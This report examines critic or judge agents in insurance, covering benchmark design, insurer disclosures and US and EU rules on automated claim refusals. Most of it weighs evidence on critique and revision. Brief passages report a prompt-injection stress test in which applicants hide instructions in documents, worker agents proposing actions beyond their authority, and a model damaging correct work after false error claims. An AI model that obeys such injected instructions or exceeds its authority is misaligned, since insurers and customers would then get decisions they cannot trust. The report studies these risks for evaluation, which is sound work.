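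The result for recoverable facts is harder to interpret. Only the three-agent pipeline could look up outside data, but the single model still handled 80.3% of the applications that depended on it correctly. The guidebook search got 85.8% right, just three applications fewer than the three-agent pipeline.

The answer key suggests why. It contains 127 acceptances, the same as the number of applications that met every rule. If those are the same applications, the key has no acceptances among the applications with a recoverable fact, even though the paper's example of such a case ends in acceptance. If the applications with an unrecoverable fact were all referrals, as intended, at least 91 of the 127 with a recoverable fact were rejections. A system could then score at least 72% on this group by rejecting every application without reading it.

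The single model may therefore have scored well because it tended to reject when it couldn't see a decisive fact. Without the outside data, it should have referred the application, but the answer key would usually have marked a referral as wrong. A fairer test would include recoverable facts that make the business acceptable, and would give all three pipelines the same outside data.

The comparison on unrecoverable facts does not have this problem, because no pipeline could find those facts. But it doesn't show which of the three agents' steps helped. The study did not test a single model with a strict checklist of required facts, which might achieve much of the gain at a lower cost. The three agents took an average of 4.72 seconds per application, compared with 1.64 seconds for the single model, but the extra time hardly matters when a review costs $40.

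Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. The three agents got 23 of the open rule violations wrong. If they referred those applications to a person, each mistake led to one unnecessary review, but if they accepted them, the insurer now covers businesses it meant to avoid. Richardson and colleagues say that the boundaries between accepting, rejecting and referring depend on the consequences of each mistake and of delay for the customer.

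The overall scores depend on the test's even mix of cases. At an insurer, 70% of applications might instead meet every rule, 10% openly break one, 10% need several facts combined, and 5% fall into each of the missing-fact groups. With the same accuracy on each type, the single model would get 90.1% right and the three agents 94.6%, so the gap would shrink from 8.9 points to 4.5.

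## Which decisions do insurers and the law reserve for people?

An insurer can choose most of its escalation triggers, but the law sets some of them. In California, for example, a health insurer can't let software refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary, regardless of its judge agent's confidence level. Property insurers in Europe and the United States have much more freedom to choose their own triggers.

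### What insurers have disclosed

The German insurer Allianz started Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under AUD 500 for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. AI agents process each claim, but a person decides whether to pay it. In Allianz's example, a woman in Adelaide loses AUD 250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut and files a claim online. A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent handles data security. Three more agents check that her policy covers spoiled food, that the weather matches her account, and that nothing suggests fraud. A payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then reviews the process and sends a summary to the person making the decision.

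The agents finish in less than five minutes. The whole claim takes a few hours to a day, so most of that time is probably spent waiting for the person. Before Nemo, such a claim could take four days or more, because handlers were busy with larger losses from the same storm.

The audit agent may not be a judge agent. Allianz says it reviews and summarises, but doesn't say it can return a faulty finding or stop a claim. If the agent only summarises, the person is the first in the process who can reject the result.

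For Nemo, Allianz promises that "payout decisions are never automated". Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* adds that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, and that employees receive training in how to challenge the AI's recommendations. Managers also have dashboards that compare AI outputs with claim outcomes. These should show how often handlers overrule the agents, but not when a handler accepts a wrong recommendation, because the output and the outcome then match.

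Allianz runs its German pet insurance differently. Customers or their agents upload documents such as invoices, software reads them, and AI models compare details such as the date and policy number with the policy data. If the system is uncertain, the claim goes to a person. In 2025 the system processed 49.7% of claims from start to finish without human involvement. The promise about payouts therefore applies to Nemo, not to the whole company. The difference may have a technical reason, since comparing a few fields with a database is easier to test than the work of seven agents. Allianz doesn't say how many of the fully automated pet claims it refused, if any.

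AIG, a large American commercial insurer, has described plans for critic agents. In February 2026 its chief executive, Peter Zaffino, told investors that AIG was "exploring the next phase" of its AI strategy. According to AlphaStreet's *American International Group Inc Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), this phase would have three kinds of agent. Knowledge assistants would supply information, advisers would draw on past cases, and critics would challenge both "as well as the underwriters decisions". A critic that also questions the human underwriter is unusual and could be useful if people make mistakes that the software doesn't.

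AIG was still building the software that would coordinate these agents and determine when a case needed more human oversight. It was already using AIG Assist, a generative AI tool for underwriters, and had extended it to seven more lines of business. Coverager's *AIG AI* quotes Zaffino as saying that coordinating agents at scale was the company's focus for 2026.

Musselwhite (2026) reports in *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution* that AIG was testing multi-agent systems by the next quarterly call. Zaffino's examples were an agent that extracts data from submissions, one that evaluates risks against the underwriting guidelines, one that compares prices with AIG's targets, and a "collaboration agent" that combines their findings. He called human oversight essential and said that AIG would be able to monitor each agent and intervene in real time. Monitoring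 is a weaker control than approving each decision, and it is unclear from these statements which decisions will need an underwriter's approval.

More than half of the claims at W.R. Berkley, a specialty insurer, settle for $5,000 or less. Its chief executive said that this invites "a lower and lower human touch" (Hemenway, 2026, *WR Berkley CEO Shares Insights on AI Adoption During Q3 Call*). A $5,000 payment limit could therefore let the company automate a large share of its claims while people still decide the most expensive ones.

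In these accounts, the companies report speed and volume but give no catch rates or false alarm rates, and no insurer appears to have published either rate for a judge agent in live use. AIG Assist, for example, helped one of AIG's property businesses quote 30% more submissions and cut the time to a quote by 55%, but those figures don't measure how many errors the checks caught.

### The American rules for all lines of insurance

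American states regulate most insurance. Their regulators work together in the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. Each state decides whether to issue its own version. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had done so, according to NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas have separate rules or guidance for insurers.

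The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) is one state's version. It covers decisions that AI makes or supports anywhere in an insurer's regulated business, including underwriting, pricing, claims payments and fraud detection. It would apply to the burst-pipe claim whether the insurer paid or refused it. The bulletin restates that, under existing law, decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", whatever tools insurers use.

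Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for managing their AI, with senior managers who answer to the board. The programme should cover testing, monitoring, record-keeping and escalation. But the bulletin doesn't require a person to approve any particular decision, so an insurer can refuse the homeowner's claim automatically if the refusal complies with other insurance law.

The controls should match the possible harm to customers and how much people take part in the final decision. An insurer that removes its claims handlers from a decision therefore needs better controls elsewhere, and a judge agent can be one of them. But the judge's approval of a claim proves little to a regulator. An examiner can ask how the insurer tested the system, which thresholds it uses and whether performance has declined over time. One test the bulletin suggests is comparing the system's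 results with expert review. An insurer could estimate its judge's catch rate the same way.

The bulletin doesn't set an acceptable error rate. The hypothetical judge that missed 80 errors in 10,000 claims might be good enough for small food claims but not for refusing large claims. The insurer must show, with its own evidence, that the judge is accurate enough for a given use.

An insurer that buys its judge from a software company is still responsible for it. Insurers are expected to investigate the supplier and, "where appropriate and available", include audit rights in the contract. This wording helps a small insurer that can't dictate terms to a large AI company, but it also means the insurer may have to defend a judge whose workings it has no right to inspect. Insurer trade groups and consumer representatives were among those who commented on the 2023 draft (NAIC, 2023).

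Regulators are moving to make AI governance part of insurers' examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is also broadening a pilot programme for evaluating how insurers use AI.

### Refusing health care

The American rules are much stricter for health insurance, where an insurer often decides whether a treatment is medically necessary before the patient receives it. This approval is called prior authorisation, and it is part of utilisation review, the wider process of checking whether care is necessary. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) reports that 84% of the 93 insurers in an NAIC survey across 16 states used AI. Among those selling individual major medical insurance, 71% were using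 or exploring it for utilisation management and 68% for prior authorisation.

Congress had not passed significant legislation on AI in health care by May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), so the main rules on using AI to deny coverage come from the states. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best known.

Suppose a doctor requests a scan of a patient's back. A worker agent drafts a refusal because the insurer's criteria require six weeks of physiotherapy first, and the file shows only two. The judge agent confirms the rule and the number of weeks. Even if both agents are right, the insurer can't send the refusal on that basis alone, because SB 1120 requires a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues to make the decision. That person must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.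 They may notice, for example, that the patient stopped physiotherapy because numbness in one leg was getting worse.

Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains that insurers may use AI tools in utilisation review if the tools meet the law's requirements, but that the tools may not "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A judge agent could still do much of the preparation by checking the worker agent's quotations, finding missing records and sending the case to the right specialist.

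It is less clear whether the law allows automatic approvals. The ban on AI decisions mentions only denials, delays and changes, which suggests that software may approve the scan. But SB 1120 also reserves determinations of medical necessity for licensed professionals, and an approval might count as one. An insurer could avoid the question by listing in advance the treatments that need no medical-necessity review.

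The word "delay" matters for the design of a judge agent, because a judge that keeps returning a draft or escalates it to a long queue keeps the patient waiting. The bill text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 1120* (2024) gives insurers at most 72 hours to decide urgent requests after they receive the information they need. An insurer that sends all refusals of urgent requests to physicians therefore needs enough physicians on duty at weekends.

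SB 1120 doesn't cover every refusal by a health insurer. If a patient's policy ended in March and the treatment took place in May, the refusal depends on dates rather than medical necessity, so the law's ban on AI decisions doesn't appear to apply.

Seven more states passed laws on this subject in 2026. According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), the laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are in force, those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah start on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois law starts a year later. RISE also lists earlier laws in California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland, for a total of 13 states. Other counts differ because the laws are hard to compare. A KFF count dated April 2026, reported by Digital Health Insights, has nine states, including Indiana, which is not on RISE's list.

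According to RISE, none of these laws lets software make the final decision on a denial, so a judge agent's approval alone can't satisfy them. The laws differ in how much the person has to do, and the table compares some of them. Its last column considers a reviewer who reads the judge's favourable verdict on a draft refusal and confirms the refusal without opening the patient's record. The answers are interpretations of the laws' wording, and courts may read it differently.

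| Law | Requirement | Would that confirmation be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed professional decides medical necessity after considering the patient's history and circumstances | No |
| Nebraska's Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act | The decision can't rest solely on an AI-based algorithm | Possibly |
| Alabama SB 63 | AI can't be the sole decision-maker, and the decision should reflect the patient's own clinical circumstances | Probably not |
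| Utah SB 319 | The reviewer exercises independent medical judgment and doesn't rely solely on another source's recommendation | No |

The word "solely" weakens the Nebraska rule described by Mondaq, because an insurer could argue that any human involvement, however brief, means the decision no longer rests solely on AI. Alabama's law adds a standard for the decision itself, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Utah's law goes further by regulating how the reviewer reaches the decision, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

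The difference affects what an insurer should show the reviewer. A page that shows the judge agent's verdict above a large "confirm" button makes independent judgment unlikely and difficult to prove. It would be safer to show the doctor's request and the patient's record, ask for a provisional decision, and then reveal the agents' conclusions. The system should also record what the reviewer opened and when. Patients have already sued health insurers over rushed or automated denials.

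Some of the laws also require insurers to disclose their use of AI. Utah's insurers will have to tell the state's insurance department and publish the information on their websites. Nebraska requires separate disclosures to the regulator, health providers and patients, as well as on a public website. According to the American Medical Association, Maryland's insurance commissioner will receive quarterly information on whether an adverse decision involved AI. A judge agent that checks a draft refusal would presumably count as AI here, even if a person wrote the draft.

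Georgia's law, which takes effect on January 1, expressly permits insurers to use AI to automate tasks (National Law Review, *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws*, 2026).

### Europe's right to a human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to every line of insurance. It limits decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the burst pipe were in Lyon, an automatic refusal of the homeowner's claim would almost certainly qualify. The article protects only individuals, so a company that runs a grocery shop couldn't use it to challenge an underwriting decision.

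An insurer may still make such a decision automatically if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer gives explicit consent. When the insurer relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer explain their side, contest the result and have a person intervene. An insurer normally needs explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, before it can base a fully automated decision on health data.

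The GDPR might therefore allow an automatic refusal for the homeowner in Lyon, with a human review afterwards, while in California the patient's case reaches a professional before the refusal. The order matters because a review on request helps only customers who know about it and are willing to argue.

Under Article 22, processing is still entirely automated if one program refuses a claim and a judge agent approves the refusal, even if an employee then forwards the result. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

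A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes the rules on automated decisions harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that lenders made the decisions, but the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if claims handlers almost always follow a judge agent's verdict, a customer could argue that the verdict was the real decision.

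In Germany, Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers decide automatically on benefits under an insurance contract when they grant the customer's request. A separate provision covers some decisions based on binding fee scales for medical treatment. An insurer can therefore pay a vet's invoice in full without human involvement, but a refusal has to satisfy Article 22 in some other way. Allianz says its privacy notices explain when it may handle claims fully automatically, and that customers can always reach a person.

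EIOPA, the EU insurance authority, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It covers AI systems in insurance that the EU AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, which include most AI for home and motor insurance. The opinion explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to these systems, and creates no new legal duties. EIOPA expects insurers to have human oversight, good records, reliable data and understandable results, in proportion to the risk.

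This is close to the NAIC's approach. The insurer in Lyon can follow EIOPA's opinion without sending every claim to a person. A judge agent could be one of its controls, but one that approves nearly everything doesn't replace oversight by staff. The company remains responsible for the outcome, and its staff need enough training to recognise when the agents are failing.

### The EU AI Act starts later and covers less

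The AI Act's oversight duties will apply to a narrow group of insurance decisions. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, as RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance publisher, notes. This entry covers only systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals. It doesn't mention claims handling or home and motor insurance, so it doesn't apply to the burst-pipe claim or to a decision on whether a health policy covers an operation.

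Under Article 14, the human overseer of a high-risk system must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse a result, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

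These articles don't require a person to approve every life insurance quote. An insurer might let its system price routine applications while trained staff monitor the results and intervene when necessary. A judge agent could flag applicants for them whose price seems inconsistent with the medical record. The agent can't be the overseer, because the Act assigns that role to natural persons. If its verdict affects the price, the agent is probably also part of the high-risk system that those people have to oversee.

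Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments published in July moved the start of these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. A system that reaches the market before the new date will have to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A life insurer that launches its underwriting agents in November 2027 could therefore use them for years without having to meet these duties. It might hesitate to add a judge agent later, in case the addition counted as a substantial modification.

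The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that standards and support measures must be in place first. The argument has some merit, since an insurer can't easily prove that its oversight is adequate before there is an agreed way to measure it. Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

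Consumer advocates objected when the Commission proposed the changes. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that people could pay higher premiums "based on predicted health status" without knowing or agreeing (Euronews, 2025). The GDPR still offers some protection during the delay, but a customer who doesn't know that a model predicted their health will struggle to challenge the price.

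### Should the law require a person?

Insurers can make a good case for automating small payments. If a human review costs $40, as in the earlier example, it adds 16% to the cost of a $250 food claim, and the customer waits longer for money that nobody disputes. Allianz says that after a storm, handlers who work on small claims have less time for badly damaged houses. The dispute is mainly about automated refusals, particularly of medical care, and hardly anyone is asking for a law that would stop automated small payments.

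Supporters of SB 1120 argued that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand a patient's medical history and needs", in the words of a statement published by the California State Senate. An insurer can solve part of this problem by giving an agent the full record. But a physician can also telephone the patient's doctor, and can lose their licence for careless work.

Under SB 1120, an insurer would need a physician for every refusal on medical grounds even if a judge agent made fewer mistakes than the physicians. The insurer could still use the more accurate agent to warn the physician about a mistaken refusal, which limits the rule's downside, but it couldn't save the physician's time by removing them from the decision.

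The consumer group Public Citizen says in *State Legislation Regulating Use of AI in Healthcare Coverage Decisions* that AI has increased denials, often wrongful ones, and that patients often can't tell whether or how a person was involved in the decision. The group supports the new state laws, but a law that only requires a human signature wouldn't solve the second problem, because a patient can't tell from a physician's signature whether the physician spent twenty minutes on the file or ten seconds.

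Maryland's quarterly reports could show how many adverse decisions involved AI, but not how many of those decisions were wrong. To find that out, independent physicians who haven't seen the agents' conclusions would have to review the original records for a sample of refusals.

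## Does adding a judge reduce errors in underwriting?

Adding a judge probably reduces errors in underwriting, but the direct evidence is a single experiment. Roy and Singh ran 500 commercial underwriting cases through a worker agent alone and through the same agent with a critic, and the share of correct recommendations rose from 92% to 96%. Nobody appears to have published a replication, or another insurance experiment that compares the same system with and without a judge. The result is more credible if the paper's figures are consistent with each other and if critique and revision also improve answers in other fields.

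### The two prompts and two of the cases

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played both roles. For each case, Roy and Singh instruct the worker to extract the risk factors, check the guidelines, and then calculate a preliminary premium, without inventing information.

The critic is instructed to act as a sceptical internal reviewer. It checks the draft against the submission and the guidelines, and may invent scenarios to test whether the decision still holds. The accuracy figures are for the recommendation that reaches the underwriter after the single round of revision, so they don't account for any errors the underwriter would then catch.

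One case involved a 15-unit apartment building from 1970 with a good loss history. According to the inspection report, the building still had its original wiring, possibly an obsolete type called knob-and-tube. The worker recommended insuring the building at a discount and did not mention updating the wiring. The critic cited the guideline on electrical systems in buildings from before 1980. The worker then kept the discount but made it conditional on an electrical update within a year, which matched the underwriter's decision.

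In the other case, a restaurant's application said it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar with cocktails. The worker missed this and recommended the standard restaurant rate. After the critic objected, the worker made the policy conditional on clarifying the alcohol sales and adding liquor-liability cover if necessary. The underwriter had independently noticed the same problem.

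In both cases the decisive evidence was already in the file, so the critic helped by reading it again with a different task.

### What changed when the critic was added

| Measure | Worker alone | Worker and critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations, all 500 cases | 92% | 96% |
| 100 simple cases | 98% | 99% |
| 250 medium cases | 93% | 97% |
| 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Risky applicants wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
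| Cases with a hallucination | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Cases with a missing risk factor | 35% | 12% |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Model cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

The critic removed roughly half of the errors at every level of difficulty, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% on simple cases, from 7% to 3% on moderately difficult ones, and from 15% to 7% on complex ones. Roy and Singh conclude that it helps most with complex cases, which is true in percentage points because those cases had more errors to remove. The improvement on simple cases amounts to one case out of 100.

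The hallucinations included a monitored alarm system that wasn't in the submission and guidelines that don't exist. The ones that remained when the critic was used were minor, and none would have affected a decision.

The critic added $0.26 per case, or $130 for all 500, and there were 20 fewer wrong recommendations, so each error avoided cost $6.50. Even if the true benefit were a tenth as large, $65 would be a good price for avoiding a mistake on a commercial policy. Roy and Singh instead compare the $0.26 with $60 to $75 of saved labour per case, but the worker agent would provide that saving without the critic.

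Some of the percentages can't be exact. Out of 500 cases, a hallucination rate of 11.3% would mean 56.5 cases, and a compliance rate of 98.5% would mean 492.5. Averaging over several runs, for example, could explain this, but the paper gives no explanation.

Roy and Singh also list the ways the full system still failed:

| Failure | Share of cases | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a subtle risk or rule | About 2% | More guidelines in the database, checklists |
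| Declined or restricted cover unnecessarily | About 3% | Adjust how strict the critic is |
| Included a small unsupported detail | About 3% | Better document search |
| Critic objected to something that was fine | About 5% | Confidence scores for objections |
| Software or integration failure | None in the test | Better error handling |

In one of the missed cases, neither agent fully recognised that a daycare on the business's premises triggered a special underwriting rule. The critic had access to the guidelines, but it was the same model as the worker, so the two may overlook the same things.

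### Why did wrong decisions only halve?

According to Roy and Singh, the critic caught 87% of genuine issues, and the worker corrected 91% of the issues the critic flagged. If those rates applied to wrong decisions, the system would fix 79% of them (0.87 × 0.91). The worker alone got 40 of the 500 cases wrong, so about 8 errors should have remained with the critic added, but 20 did.

One reason may be that a case can have an "issue" without the decision being wrong. The critic flagged 45% of cases, with an average of 2.3 flags in each, or about 520 in total. At its precision of 88%, about 455 of these were genuine. Only 40 decisions were wrong, so most of the genuine flags can't have involved a wrong decision. Many were presumably for missing sources or minor risk factors. A critic could therefore catch 87% of all issues but a much smaller share of the ones that determine the decision.

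Another possible reason is that only 78% of flags led to a revision. If the 91% success rate applies only to those revisions, the expected number of remaining errors rises from 8 to about 15.

The critic may also have turned correct decisions into wrong ones. The paper doesn't say how often this happened, but its statistical test offers a clue. McNemar's test compares the number of cases that the critic repaired, *b*, with the number that it spoiled, *c*. A common version calculates

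(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

and a larger result means a smaller *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the critic had no real effect. Errors fell from 40 to 20, so *b* − *c* is 20. If the critic had repaired 20 cases and spoiled none, the *p*-value would be far below the reported 0.003. A value of 0.003 fits about 31 repaired cases and 11 spoiled ones.

This would explain the whole gap. Repairing 31 of 40 wrong decisions is a 78% success rate, almost exactly what the catch and correction rates predict. That leaves 9 errors, and the 11 new ones bring the total back up to 20. But this explanation is inferred from one rounded number, in a paper where other numbers are slightly off. Roy and Singh could settle the question by publishing the two counts.

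The remaining errors also suggest that the critic made the worker more cautious. Wrongly accepted risks fell from 18 to 5, while all other errors fell only from 22 to 15. In the failure list, unnecessary refusals or restrictions account for about 3% of cases, also roughly 15. Roy and Singh call this arguably the safer kind of mistake, though the insurer loses business if a good applicant given an unnecessary condition buys a policy elsewhere.

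An insurer also shouldn't escalate every case this critic flags. The critic flagged about 225 cases, and at most 40 of those had a wrong decision, so the decision would have been correct in at least 82% of the escalated cases. Escalating only the more severe flags might help, but the paper doesn't report results by severity.

### The stress tests

Roy and Singh ran four smaller tests with deliberately difficult cases. Among 30 cases with contradictory data, the worker alone detected the contradiction in 13 and the full system in 27. Among 20 cases from unfamiliar lines of business, the worker alone deferred to a person in 4 and the full system in all 20. In 25 tests of whether the system stayed within its authority, the worker alone suggested actions beyond it 7 times, and the full system never did.

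The last test was for prompt injection, where an applicant hides instructions in a document to manipulate the agent. All 15 attempts failed, both with the critic and against the worker alone, so this test can't show whether the critic adds any protection. The sample is also small. Even if 18% of such attacks worked, there would be about a 5% chance that all 15 would fail (0.82¹⁵).

### Is it the critic or the extra computation?

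The system with a critic spent almost twice as much on computation as the worker alone. A fair test would have given the worker alone the same budget. The worker could have used it to reason for longer, reread the file with a checklist, or write several drafts and take a vote among them.

This omission is common and often changes the result. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. It found 123 comparisons in which the multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model and the study also reported a baseline that sampled several answers. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared against that stronger baseline.

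One of the audited studies shows how this happens. A single model averaged 67.0% across 14 combinations of model and test. Five agents that debated their answers reached 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote among the answers the five agents gave before reading one another's scored 74.7%, so the debate itself lowered the score by 3.2 points.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes crediting a multi-agent system with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the relevant resource, such as money or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). By this rule, Roy and Singh's result shows that the full system is better than the cheaper one, but it doesn't show that the critic is the reason.

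*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. With equal reasoning budgets, single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems on questions that require combining several facts. The restaurant case also requires combining facts, in this case from the application and the menu.

There is also a theoretical limit to what messages between agents can add. If all agents see the same material, as when a critic reads the same file as the worker, their messages can't add information about the right answer. They can only help the model use what it has. A critic that can look up the restaurant's liquor licence can add information, so its advantage would be harder to reproduce with extra computation.

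The evidence is mixed. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), small models wrote eight solutions to a mathematics problem, criticised and revised each one four times, and then voted. On one set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B got 56.2% right this way and 49.8% with a plain vote among eight solutions. However, the revision method used much more computation, with 104 model calls compared with 8 for the plain vote.

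In another test, the model revised its answer without a written critique. For the smallest model tested, a plain vote scored 29.4%, revision without a critique 55.6%, and revision with one 58.0%. Most of the gain came from another attempt at the problem, and the critique added only 2.4 points. A fair underwriting test would therefore also need an arm in which the worker revises its draft without receiving any objections.

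### When do critique and revision improve answers?

Early research on self-correction was discouraging. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found no convincing evidence that models could improve their answers to general tasks using only their own feedback. Several positive results depended on unfair experimental setups. One system stopped revising once its answer matched the answer key, so it could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Another study gave the model poor instructions for its first attempt and good ones for its revision.

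Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models could usually fix an error when given reliable feedback, and that producing the feedback was the hard part. Self-correction worked when an outside tool could check the answer, or when the answer split into parts that were easy to verify. Underwriting partly meets the second condition, since checking whether a submission mentions an alarm system is easier than writing the whole recommendation. Judging whether a risk is acceptable is harder to split into such parts, which might be why hallucinations fell by two-thirds and wrong decisions only by half.

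*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that newer models, especially those built for reasoning, could correct their own answers to mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, although each extra round helped less. Roy and Singh's limit of one round therefore looks sensible.

**Good workers have more to lose.** Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models in 82 combinations of model and task, and asking for a revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them. If *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *H* the share of correct answers that it spoils, then

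change in accuracy = (1 − *A*)*R* − *AH*.

When *A* is high, revision has few wrong answers to repair and many correct ones it can spoil. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, one model in Zhang's study, first answered 1,220 of 1,319 arithmetic problems correctly (92.5%). Revision repaired 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 correct ones. The model often hit its limit on reasoning length, so it might do better with a higher limit.

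Roy and Singh's worker had nearly the same starting accuracy. With the inferred 31 repairs and 11 spoiled decisions, the critic repaired 78% of the worker's wrong decisions (*R*) and spoiled 2.4% of its correct ones (*H*), which gives the reported gain of 4 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus spoiled about the same share of its correct answers (2.5%) but repaired only 27% of its wrong ones, so the underwriting critic was more useful because it found real errors more often.

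At those same rates, the critic would stop helping once the worker alone was about 97% accurate, so an insurer that upgrades its worker should test the critic again. Roy and Singh suggest a lighter review for simple cases, mainly to save time. The worker was already 98% accurate on those cases, so a lighter review might also prevent the critic from making some correct decisions wrong.

**Is a different model a better critic?** Outside insurance, the experiment closest to Roy and Singh's design is in Tanveer's *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026). A worker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Each reviewer accepted or rejected the same first solutions, and the worker revised each rejected solution once.

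| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Same model as the worker | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The same-model reviewer caught the most errors, but the improvement from 52% to 58% could be due to chance. It also rejected 18 correct solutions. The worker kept 15 of these and changed the other three, all of which became wrong. The reviewer from another developer caught fewer errors, but it rejected only one correct solution and caused none to become wrong.

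The study is small, and the six-point difference between the two reviewers could also be chance. Tanveer counted the 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews that were unreadable as acceptances, which lowered both its catch rate and its false alarm rate. Still, a same-model critic with an 85% catch rate produced no clear benefit here, so Roy and Singh's 87% is weak evidence of benefit by itself. Roy and Singh tested only one model, and suggest that a critic trained on past underwriting reviews might do better.

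The best current models are very good at acting on correct feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models writing tasks with strict requirements, such as an exact word count, and used a program to report every remaining violation. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, compared with 56% for Qwen3 32B.

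The same willingness to act on feedback is a problem when the feedback is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that were falsely told their work contained an error. In 35% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the accusation and damaged correct work. In one example, a user claimed that an approved exchange rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol had the figure changed based on a pasted line of text, although the company's records listed 0.92 as the approved rate for the period.

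Tanveer's worker tended to ignore objections, which protected its answers. A model that accepted more objections might have changed many more correct answers to wrong ones. An insurer that uses a newer worker therefore needs a critic that raises few false objections. The insurer could also require the critic to cite the passage behind each objection, and let the worker reject any objection that the file doesn't support.

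Keeping the critic separate may help even if it uses the same model. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) showed models the same false statement either as their own earlier thought or as something from a user or a tool. The models were much more likely to point out the error when it seemed to come from elsewhere. Their final answers didn't become more accurate, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. But an explicit objection is still useful to an insurer because the underwriter can read it.

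**Repeating the critique.** Running the critic several times would make its verdicts steadier, but not necessarily right. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two small models score their own solutions many times. If *p* is the probability that a model scores a particular wrong solution at least as high as a correct one, they split it into two parts:

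*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part measures systematic error and the second measures inconsistency. Extra computation kept reducing inconsistency, while systematic error fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that systematic error would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking errors. A second reading would help a critic that sometimes overlooks old wiring, but not one that never connects a daycare with the special rule.

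Comparing solutions side by side worked better than scoring each one alone. An underwriting system could try this by having the worker write several drafts and the critic choose among them, although the extra drafts would add to the cost.

### Where did the cases come from?

Roy and Singh took their 500 cases from a Snorkel AI dataset of about 1,000 underwriting conversations, apparently the same material as UNDERWRITE. In Snorkel AI's *Building the benchmark* (2025), the applicants are fictional companies, and the underwriter knows only what a brief online form or email might contain. Dsouza and colleagues list the company's operations, revenue, payroll and a basic description of its property among the inputs, but not the inspection reports or menus that are decisive in Roy and Singh's two examples.

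The reference answers also seem to differ. Snorkel AI generates its answers with a program, while Roy and Singh describe a consensus of experienced underwriters, with a senior reviewer settling disagreements. Roy and Singh may have added documents and expert decisions to the original cases, but they don't explain this in their paper. Anyone repeating the experiment would need any such additions.

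The mix of tasks also matters. In Snorkel AI's 2025 tests, models averaged 78% accuracy on deductibles and 38% on recommending other products. Roy and Singh report results by difficulty but not by type of task, so it is unclear which tasks the critic improved.

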